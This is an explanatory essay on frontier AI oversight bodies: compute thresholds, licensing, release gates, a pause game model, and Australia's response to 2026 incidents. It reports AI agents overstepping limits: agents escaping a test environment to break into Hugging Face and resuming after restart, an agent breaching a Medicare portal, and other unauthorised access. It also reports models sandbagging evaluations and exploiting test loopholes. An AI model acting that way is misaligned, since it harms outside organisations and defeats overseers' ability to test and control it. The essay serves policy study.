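# The scope of oversight bodies for frontier AI developers: shared functions or power over development

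## What oversight bodies can do and where in AI development they act

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use for training, their revenue, or both. An oversight body is any public or private organisation that tests, audits, supervises or regulates frontier developers. Governments have set up several since 2023, and the industry is planning one. These bodies differ widely in what they are allowed to do.

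Some oversight bodies perform only shared functions. They run common tests, collect accident reports, write standards and circulate findings once for all developers, and leave every decision about a model to the company that built it. Comprehensive powers extend to development itself. A body with these powers can decide whether a company may train a given model, how it trains it, whether its own staff may use it, and when work has to pause. The dispute over which of the two a body should have is about who may command a powerful industry as well as about safety. It is hard to follow without knowing what happens inside a developer before the public sees anything.

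### One model from plan to monitoring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes developing a general-purpose AI system as a multi-stage process. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because part of its development became public before its release.

Developers begin by planning how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing power, or compute, its training will use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, for its own budget, whereas test results exist only after development and effects on the public only after release. A body that wants a say before training starts therefore has to work from plans. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*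 (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give governments a description of current and upcoming training runs, with the architecture, compute, data and training objectives.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, using a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then makes the raw model usable by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so there may be no single moment when a model is finished. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had for the first time given other AI models a significant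 role in supervising training, in Astra's case. OpenAI also paused the training of new models for two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks.

A developer's own staff usually get to use a working model first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, where it already performs real tasks. The internal version can be riskier than the public one. Companies often run "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Internal use can also begin long before a model is announced. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note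 in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April; for OpenAI's GPT-4 the gap was about six months. Some models may never leave the company, a possibility raised in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a body whose authority begins at release would have no authority over them.

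In pre-release evaluation, outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. The testing tends to be short. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had three weeks with GPT-5, according to Delaney and colleagues. Evaluation is also less conclusive than it sounds, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can exploit loopholes in the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these problems among the ways a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

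OpenAI evaluated Astra itself and in August slowed the model's release because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed the model at the "Critical" level of its own safety rules because, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under those rules, a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company's rules therefore apply earlier in development than an outside body could act if it saw the model only at the end.

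OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

After that, monitoring begins, and what is monitored keeps changing. The change log of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, lists updated alignment evaluations on 22 September and, a week later, a new appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. Most incident reports also come at this stage. In them, a developer tells an oversight body that its system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A developer can't report an incident until it knows about it, and Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened.

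### The scale of powers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes most of the tools an oversight body could use, from voluntary certification to a licence for development. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body may do | Where in development it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Receive incident reports, risk assessments or training plans | Any stage, though often after the event |
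| Test with consent | Examine a model that the developer hands over | Usually shortly before release |
| Set standards | Define good practice for testing, security and safeguards | Any stage |
| Audit | Check a developer's practice against a standard | Any stage, at intervals |
| Compel information | Demand documents and inspect premises | Any stage the body knows about |
| Fine | Penalise a breach | After the breach |
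| Hold a release gate | Refuse the approval without which a model may not come out | Between evaluation and release |
| Issue a stop order | Halt training, internal use or release, or withdraw a model | From training onwards |
| License training | Decide who may train a model and on what conditions | Before training |

The order is only rough. A duty to report, backed by heavy fines, may constrain a company more than a standard it is free to ignore, and the value of an audit depends on how much the auditor gets to see. But the scale has two fairly clear breaks. The first four powers can rest on developers' consent, while the rest generally require a law or at least a binding contract. The second break comes after fines. A developer that faces a fine still makes the decision and pays later if it decided wrongly, whereas at a release gate it must first persuade the oversight body. Anderljung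 and colleagues compare this to the requirement that drug makers properly test a medicine before selling it.

A release gate falls between shared functions and comprehensive powers because it takes the release decision away from the company but leaves training and internal use alone. Anderljung and colleagues think this may be too little for models that could cause large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before release, developers use it internally and in small-scale trials, and a company may profit from a model it never intends to release. A licence for development could instead require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. A few precedents exist. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. Anderljung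 and colleagues would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate, and they warned in 2023 that it could burden the systems of that time disproportionately to their risks.

The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones. A regulator cannot fine a breach it does not know about, and an oversight body can order a training run stopped only if someone outside the developer knows about the run.

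### Scope, power and legitimacy

Debates about oversight often conflate scope, power and legitimacy. A body's scope is the set of companies, models, risks and stages of development within its remit. Its power is what it may do about them. Its legitimacy is the reason anyone should accept its use of that power.

Oversight can have a wide scope but little power, or the reverse, as the laws and bills that Kwon and Casper compared show. California and New York expressly include internal use in their rules, but give regulators little power: developers must give summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and nobody independent verifies the summaries. A federal bill from 2025 would give regulators considerable power by letting them request a company's code, data and model weights, but enforcement would apply only once the company released the system to outsiders.

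An oversight body can have functions and power without being legitimate. Legitimacy can come from the consent of the companies concerned, a legislature's vote, control over a market that developers want to enter, or recognised expertise. These sources can establish legitimacy with different people. An association of developers may have every member's consent but no claim on the public that bears the risk. A ministry may have statutory authority but too few engineers to judge the information it receives. Kolt and colleagues list what a government body needs before developers should entrust it with sensitive reports: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Only the third concerns power in the narrow sense. Whether companies accept a body in practice is a separate matter, since they may obey one they think illegitimate or ignore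 a legitimate one.

An objection to oversight can therefore concern a body's scope, power or legitimacy, and an assurance about one does not address the others. Someone who does not want officials to read training plans objects to scope, someone who does not want them to halt a training run objects to power, and someone who distrusts a body because the industry pays for it objects to its legitimacy.

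### Compute thresholds

Before an oversight body can act, someone must decide which models it covers, usually by setting a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold in general as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value on some measurable quantity gets more scrutiny.

California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would reach that total in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law therefore applies to a model that took 9 × 10^25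 operations in its first run and another 2 × 10^25 afterwards, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Compute has practical advantages over other measures. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting it, data centre operators may be able to check the count, and the developer can estimate it before training begins. A rule based on test results or user numbers could hardly impose duties at the planning stage.

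The training-compute threshold is still a poor measure of danger, mainly because it ignores compute at the time of use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. The second model would fall a hundredfold below the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that an older model may not benefit much from vastly more compute than normal, but adds that developers are quickly getting better at making models use extra compute well. It suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of compute when answering.

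A second problem is that better algorithms produce the same ability with less training, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The threshold also doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people depend on it. The California Legislature (2025) found in its own statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A developer might also split one large training run across many small, unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless, and either condition could stop holding.

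Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should serve at most as a first filter, an easy way to find the developers that deserve a closer look, and Ansari takes much the same position. This seems right, provided that the closer look follows. The threshold itself determines only which developers are covered. In California, developers that cross it have transparency duties, whereas the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use a similar threshold to trigger a pause in development.

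### Four questions, and two ways for a limit to fail

Bodies as unlike as a testing institute and a market regulator become comparable when one puts the same questions to each:

- What may the body do?
- How early in development does it reach?
- What does its authority rest on?
- What happens when a developer refuses?

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five proposals in a similar way, by asking why to govern, what, who and how. They thought timing important but left out the question of when, because the proposals rarely discussed sequence. Timing is hard to leave out, however, because internal deployment lasts weeks or months.

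The question about refusal is a check on the answers to the other questions. A developer may resist by denying access, reporting late or in part, declining to join, suing, lobbying against the body, or moving work out of its reach. If an institute's charter includes testing but any company may refuse to be tested, the institute has no power to test when it matters most.

Resistance is the most likely reason an oversight body would be unable to do even its limited job. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel disclosure of that information. Legal duties do not always solve this problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite some evidence from medicine that suggests low compliance even when reporting adverse events is mandatory. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies judge for themselves whether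 it covered them, so many did nothing. An oversight body may also fail because it has too few staff or because its computer systems are too insecure for developers to trust.

The opposite failure is for a body to gain power without a decision by anyone entitled to grant it. Suppose an institute tests models only with consent, but investors, insurers and ministries come to treat its approval as a condition of release. The institute can then in effect block a release, though no legislature voted to give it that power. The sign of this failure is a developer that waits for permission it does not legally need. Openly extending a mandate is different. California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover more kinds of information, and each time legislators made the decision and answered for it.

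A remedy for one failure can cause the other. The power to demand documents would help a body from which developers withhold information, but it would also let that body pressure developers over decisions outside its remit.

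## The arguments for and against limiting oversight to shared functions

People who want to limit oversight bodies to shared functions usually accept common tests and incident reports, but they object to a body that can also order a developer to stop. They base their case partly on philosophy's well-developed account of when one party has authority over another, and partly on experience with regulators in other industries.

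### Authority that serves those who obey it

The philosopher Joseph Raz set out that account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate over a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. A captain who wants to reach the quay, for example, usually does better by following a harbour pilot's instructions, because the pilot knows the sandbanks. Raz added that an authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. They should then let the directive replace their own weighing of those reasons, because they gain nothing from having an authority if they reopen the question every time.

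Raz thought governments have this kind of authority only over some people and on some matters, though they tend to claim it over whatever they choose to regulate. In an example close to the present subject, he said a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, because she knows more about them than its officials do.

One argument for a limit is that an oversight body should have authority over the work frontier developers have in common, but not over decisions where a developer's own knowledge is better. No company can see its competitors' near misses or test its own model against theirs under equal conditions, and each has good reason to want both. A common body can meet those needs better than any developer could alone. But the engineers who built a model know more about it than any official, so a company that deferred to officials on how to train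 it would probably make worse decisions.

One can accept Raz's test and still reject this conclusion, because the reasons that apply to a developer go beyond its own interests and include the reason not to endanger people who gain nothing from the risk. A company with investors and rivals may understand its model perfectly and still give that reason too little weight. It would then do better to follow a body that knows less but has no stake in the outcome. Raz also allowed that an authority can achieve what its subjects each have reason to achieve but cannot achieve separately. If every developer has reason to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone, a body that could slow all of them would pass his test. Raz's account therefore does not limit oversight to shared functions, but anyone who wants to go further must show which decisions developers make badly and why the body would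 make better ones.

The test also does not consider democratic approval, so a private institute could pass it without any legislature's consent, while a ministry with a clear statutory mandate could fail. Anyone who thinks legitimacy comes from democratic procedure will find the test incomplete, particularly for frontier AI, because most of the people exposed to the risk can vote but have no say inside the company developing it.

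Subsidiarity, the principle that a central body should act only where smaller units cannot manage, also supports a similar limit. Under the Treaty on European Union, in areas outside its exclusive powers, the Union acts only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. By analogy, each company would decide about its own training, and a common body would run the tests that every company would otherwise duplicate.

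But subsidiarity's wording about scale and effects also supports broader oversight. A failure in one company's laboratory can damage systems in countries where the company has no office, and no developer can manage a risk that its rivals create. The analogy is also weak because subsidiarity distributes power among governments, each of which answers to some public, whereas a decision left to a company is outside public control.

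### Ignorance, capture and control of research

The first practical objection is that regulators know little about frontier risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe considerable uncertainty and disagreement about what these risks are, when they will arise and how to respond. They think the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce that uncertainty. A regulator that approves training runs needs a standard for doing so. It will block useful work if the standard is too strict and give false assurance if it is too lax.

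Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model, with duties that apply once a developer's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so rules based on one model's properties soon go out of date. Rules for a company can also cover its wider practices, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets or whether it would notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems. Ignorance about future models matters less here, because an inspector can judge these practices without predicting what the next model will be able to do. The proposal does not settle how much power the inspector should have. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that both lenient and strict requirements would fit their structure, and they endorse neither.

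Another answer is to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a company planning a frontier training run might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. The regulator would then have to judge the company's argument, which is easier than knowing more than the company does. But if the science can't yet support a confident safety case, a strict regulator will refuse every run and a lax one will approve runs because the documents are well written. The evidence may also be unreliable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites work showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise.

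The second worry is that the industry will capture its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies have more reason to seek control over licensing than over a body that only publishes test results, because licensing can keep competitors out. There are grounds for suspicion in this debate too. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which considers licensing, although the paper states that their names imply no endorsement by their employers. The advocacy group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, suggests funding an American regulator through fees from the companies it regulates. To protect the regulator from political control, its commissioners would serve staggered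 terms and be drawn about equally from the two main parties.

Weak bodies can also be captured, but for a different reason. An institute that can test models only with developers' consent has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with them, since any developer can withhold its next model. A legal right of access removes that dependence. This is a good argument for powers to obtain information, but a weaker one for licensing powers, because licences are just as valuable to established companies when the regulator has secure access.

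The last of these objections concerns state control over research. A ministry that can halt training for safety can also halt the work of a company it dislikes, or demand a private look at capabilities with military uses. ControlAI's scheme shows how far a regulator's powers could extend. It would need to license:

- any training run above 10^25 operations
- any data centre that performs more than 10^17 operations a second
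- applications built on a licensed model, for each declared purpose and sector

A security board could also order the shutdown of dangerous models. The training threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 by Belfield's figure, would have needed a licence. A data centre just above the compute threshold of 10^17 operations per second would take more than three years to finish a single training run of licensable size, so the scheme covers facilities well behind the frontier. Certain prohibitions would apply even below the thresholds. One would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, yet OpenAI has already given other models a significant role in supervising the training of Astra.

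Belfield's narrower version would cover perhaps five to ten companies, each of which makes a frontier training run only once or twice a year, at a cost no university could afford. Regulators already pre-approve some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches without controlling biology or engineering in general. Belfield openly assumes that capability will continue to depend heavily on training compute, which is the proposal's weak point. If it does not, a regulator would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and licensing could expand from ten companies to a hundred. People who fear state control expect this kind of expansion, though constitutional limits on licensing might restrain it in the United States.

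### Risks to people who never agreed

One argument for extending oversight beyond shared functions is that AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A developer that agrees to a test can accept risks to its own model and business, but it can't consent on behalf of a hospital whose records an AI agent might open. Anderljung and colleagues describe such harms as negative externalities, which a company has too little reason to avoid because they fall on others. They consider self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, models in wide use are hard to control, and models can spread quickly enough to escape their makers' safeguards.

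Supporters of limited oversight usually reply that if injured outsiders can sue, liability gives the company a reason to be careful, and no official needs to read its training plans. Liability works best when the damage is moderate, the victim knows who caused it and the company can pay. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and no court can recall a stolen model. Some victims may not know they have been harmed.

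A separate argument is that if a model can injure someone while its developer is still training or testing it, even a release gate comes too late. Mehta counts internal deployment among the least governed areas of AI, because product rules mostly apply on external release. Some of the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggest would therefore govern development itself, for example by having developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next.

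Belfield would extend authority in stages from a model's release back to its training. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres, and a run that broke the rules should be halted. Regulators might also decide on release, and an international agency might later monitor the national regimes. Unlike many proposals, this one addresses companies that reject oversight, by preventing them from accumulating the advanced chips that frontier training needs. This would work only as well as the government could control chips, which is another reason the scheme depends on training compute.

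In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) put less weight on licences and more on who can intervene. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. By this definition, a body that can only test, warn and publish has no control. They write that outsiders can do those things at most laboratories today but cannot stop anything.

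Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps for giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop an AI company. First, the company publishes who inside it can halt training or deployment, how long it takes to build a system, and how long it takes to check one. It then gives the supervisor the authority to stop it by contract, and law later makes the arrangement binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication now, because a single company can do that next week on its own. They examined fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the automatic trading halt on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

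A contractual power to stop development meets some of the objections to state power, since the developer has agreed to it and no ministry holds it. But a company can decline to sign the contract or let it lapse, and its competitors remain free to keep developing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a mere claim.

Mehta's design falls between a clearinghouse and a regulator. Developers and outside testers would send reports on internal systems to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with responses prepared in advance, such as cutting off a system's network access. A second layer would score each system's risk by multiplying its training compute by factors for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. If two models had equal compute and autonomy, one with a reach of 0.5 would score five times as high as one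 with a reach of 0.1, and its developer would have to accept tighter safeguards.

Mehta would measure testing in hours, weighted by the tester's independence and access. Under the placeholder values for access, 100 hours of testing count as 20 if the tester can only query the model, and as 100 if the tester has its full weights. Because a model with little testing needs larger safeguards, restricting access would increase the safeguards a developer must provide. This is an ingenious answer to partial refusal, but it does not yet cover complete refusal, because Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that would later become a statutory regime.

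### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Whether consent is enough depends partly on what developers want from one another. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous capability or race ahead. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this choice, known in game theory as an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for one developer | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
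|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 3 |
| It races while the other pauses | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other developer pauses. In the assurance game, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. Two developers who each give the other a 40% chance of pausing will both race, because racing is worth 1.8 and pausing 1.6, although both would prefer a joint pause. If inspectors raise that estimate to 80%, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.6, so both will pause. Shared verification can therefore be enough to bring about a joint pause without threats.

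In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other developer pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + 1. Racing gains 1 whatever the other developer does, so better information about the rival doesn't change which choice is better. If breaking the pause carries a penalty F and is detected with probability d, pausing becomes the better choice only when d × F is greater than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten. Reports and inspections raise d, but they can't make pausing the better choice if F is zero, and setting F requires a power to enforce.

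Developers could avoid this result because they face the same choice repeatedly, and each can punish a broken pause by racing from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ). They outweigh the gain when δ is above one third, so moderately patient developers could keep a pause going without a regulator. However, detection has to be quick, because δ must be above about 0.58 if cheating stays hidden for two rounds. The threat of punishment fails completely if a one-round lead is decisive, as people who expect AI to accelerate AI research fear.

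It is hard to tell which game describes the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company which pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Neither point shows which game applies, because pausing alone is the worst outcome in both. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that the others had stopped.

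Company leaders said in September 2026 that they would like to slow down together, which suggests an assurance game, but such statements are easy to make. Companies' financial commitments suggest the opposite. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with such commitments loses a lot by pausing. Incentives may also differ between companies. A single developer that gains from racing while others pause can be enough to start a race, since the others will expect it to cheat and stop pausing themselves.

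Both games omit the public's payoffs. If each developer got 3 from racing and 2 from a joint pause, they would all prefer to race, and a shared body would have no dilemma to solve. Any harm would fall on other people, and only someone acting for those people would have a reason to intervene.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 tested these arguments in practice. In the first, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of findings by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, the problems ran from May to July, and no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI cleaned up the affected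 service and restarted its evaluations, the agents resumed part of the forbidden behaviour within days.

A release gate would have made no difference, since the agents were still being tested. A duty to report incidents might have produced only an inconclusive report in May, because the company did not yet understand what it was seeing. A licence could have required better isolation of test environments, but whoever drafted that condition would have had to foresee a failure that OpenAI's own engineers missed, which supports the argument from ignorance.

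Sharing information did help after the incident. Once OpenAI had disclosed it, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations without being ordered to, and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This search is the best evidence from these months of what common reporting can achieve.

The restart of the evaluations is a reason to give an outside supervisor more power. A supervisor who could keep the evaluations switched off until someone could explain the behaviour might have prevented its return. This power would be much narrower than control over training. To use it, the supervisor would have to learn of the problem within days, either from someone at the company who recognised it or by being close enough to see it independently.

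The second incident was less sophisticated but showed more about delay. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

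The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days without Australia knowing. A legal reporting deadline could have removed most of those 29 days, but not the earlier weeks, when OpenAI was apparently unaware of the breach. Detecting a breach sooner requires monitoring during training and testing. The nine-day delay inside the Australian government shows that a reporting duty also needs a competent recipient, which power over developers cannot provide.

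OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI's response was not good enough. By then the company had introduced live monitoring and alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Publicity had evidently changed OpenAI's practice without any new law.

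Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If victims can't detect a breach, a government can't enforce a reporting duty by waiting for their complaints. Its chance of detecting one depends on access to the developer's records. Together, the two incidents make a strong case for legal access to those records and a more tentative one for a narrow power to halt testing, but neither shows that officials should decide what a company may train.

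### Australia moves towards enforcement

Until July 2026, Australia was moving towards a limited role for government. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI and preferred existing, technology-neutral law. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the government shelved ten planned guardrails that December. The AI Safety Institute the government was setting up had only shared functions: monitoring, testing, sharing information and advising existing regulators.

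Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a move towards Australian standards for AI on 15 July 2026, eight weeks before OpenAI sent its email, although some reports present the later change as a response to OpenAI. The breach made the policy more urgent and probably stricter.

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties sent Albanese a letter with its early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). To train new models in Australia, companies would have to give security agencies early access to them. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) covered an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, which raised a question about the independence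 of the advice itself.

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed in late November with 46 recommendations. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), they include independent evaluation and auditing, deadlines for incident reports, and a framework with penalties. Evaluators embedded in a laboratory would have much the same access as its employees. The report also recommends licensing infrastructure such as large data centres, but this is because of electricity, water and location, and the licence would not cover training a model. The summary lists no power to halt training or block a release.

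One recommendation addresses the tension between learning about incidents and punishing them. Companies would have to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but regulators could not use that information to impose penalties. They could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the committee would give up part of the penalty to make detection more likely. This is sensible when the company holds nearly all the evidence, provided that the independent investigators are good enough for the remaining threat of penalties to deter it.

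The government had already announced its own plan on 10 November. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that breached safety obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents to the government quickly, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, so separate bodies would handle testing and punishment. The obligations would cover development as well as deployment. Officials are also considering a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

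Much of this is still only planned. The government accepted 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review of the breach, but these call for officials to consider reporting requirements and create no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the government had not set the size of the penalties, and it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any existing law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

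The plan is to use market access as leverage against companies that refuse, since the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. The committee's early-access condition would reach fewer companies, because it would apply only to those that want to train models there. For laboratories that train elsewhere, the committee suggests meeting the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Some of these institutes can test only what a developer chooses to hand over.

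## Two precedents from nuclear power and weapons control

Two nuclear oversight bodies have long depended on what the parties they inspect agree to show them. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to evaluate one another's reactors. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and it checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Both started with narrow mandates, and both eventually faced a party that would not cooperate. People who design oversight for AI often cite these bodies as models, usually thinking of the years when they worked well, but it is easier to judge whether a narrow mandate can hold by looking at the years when they struggled.

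### An inspectorate owned by the industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that complying with regulations was not enough, and urged the industry to write and enforce higher standards of its own. The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to a GAO audit for Congress, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The utilities pay for INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept all its legal powers, and INPO received none. Unlike FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, INPO cannot fine a member.

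INPO's main work is evaluating plants, which it did about every 17 months at the time of the audit. A team watches crews hand over shifts, maintain equipment and control radiation, and compares what it sees with objectives that are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. Each utility decides how to meet these objectives. The team presents its findings to the utility's executives at an "exit meeting", and INPO assigns the plant a numbered category. In the 1980s, the lowest category was 5.

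The institute also reviews accidents and near misses from every plant, picks out those that could happen elsewhere and circulates reports on them. In February 1990, for example, it warned utilities about a type of relief valve whose nozzles several plants had set wrongly. NRC staff were drafting a notice on the same valves and dropped it as a duplicate. GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years, during which the NRC issued about 90 notices a year. Utilities still received the warnings, but the public did not, because INPO keeps its reports confidential, whereas the NRC publishes its notices. The public could still read the event reports that individual plants had to file with the NRC, but could not see when the regulator judged that a problem at one plant might exist at others. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already reported the same problem.

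INPO officials defended the secrecy to the auditors, arguing that employees would be less candid if outsiders could read the results, and that a utility under public criticism would do what the rules required instead of aiming higher. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for the reports and lost. The 1992 appeal ruling, as the Department of Justice summarises it, allows the government to withhold business information that a company submits voluntarily and does not customarily make public. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees. People designing incident reports for AI face the same trade-off between candour and public knowledge.

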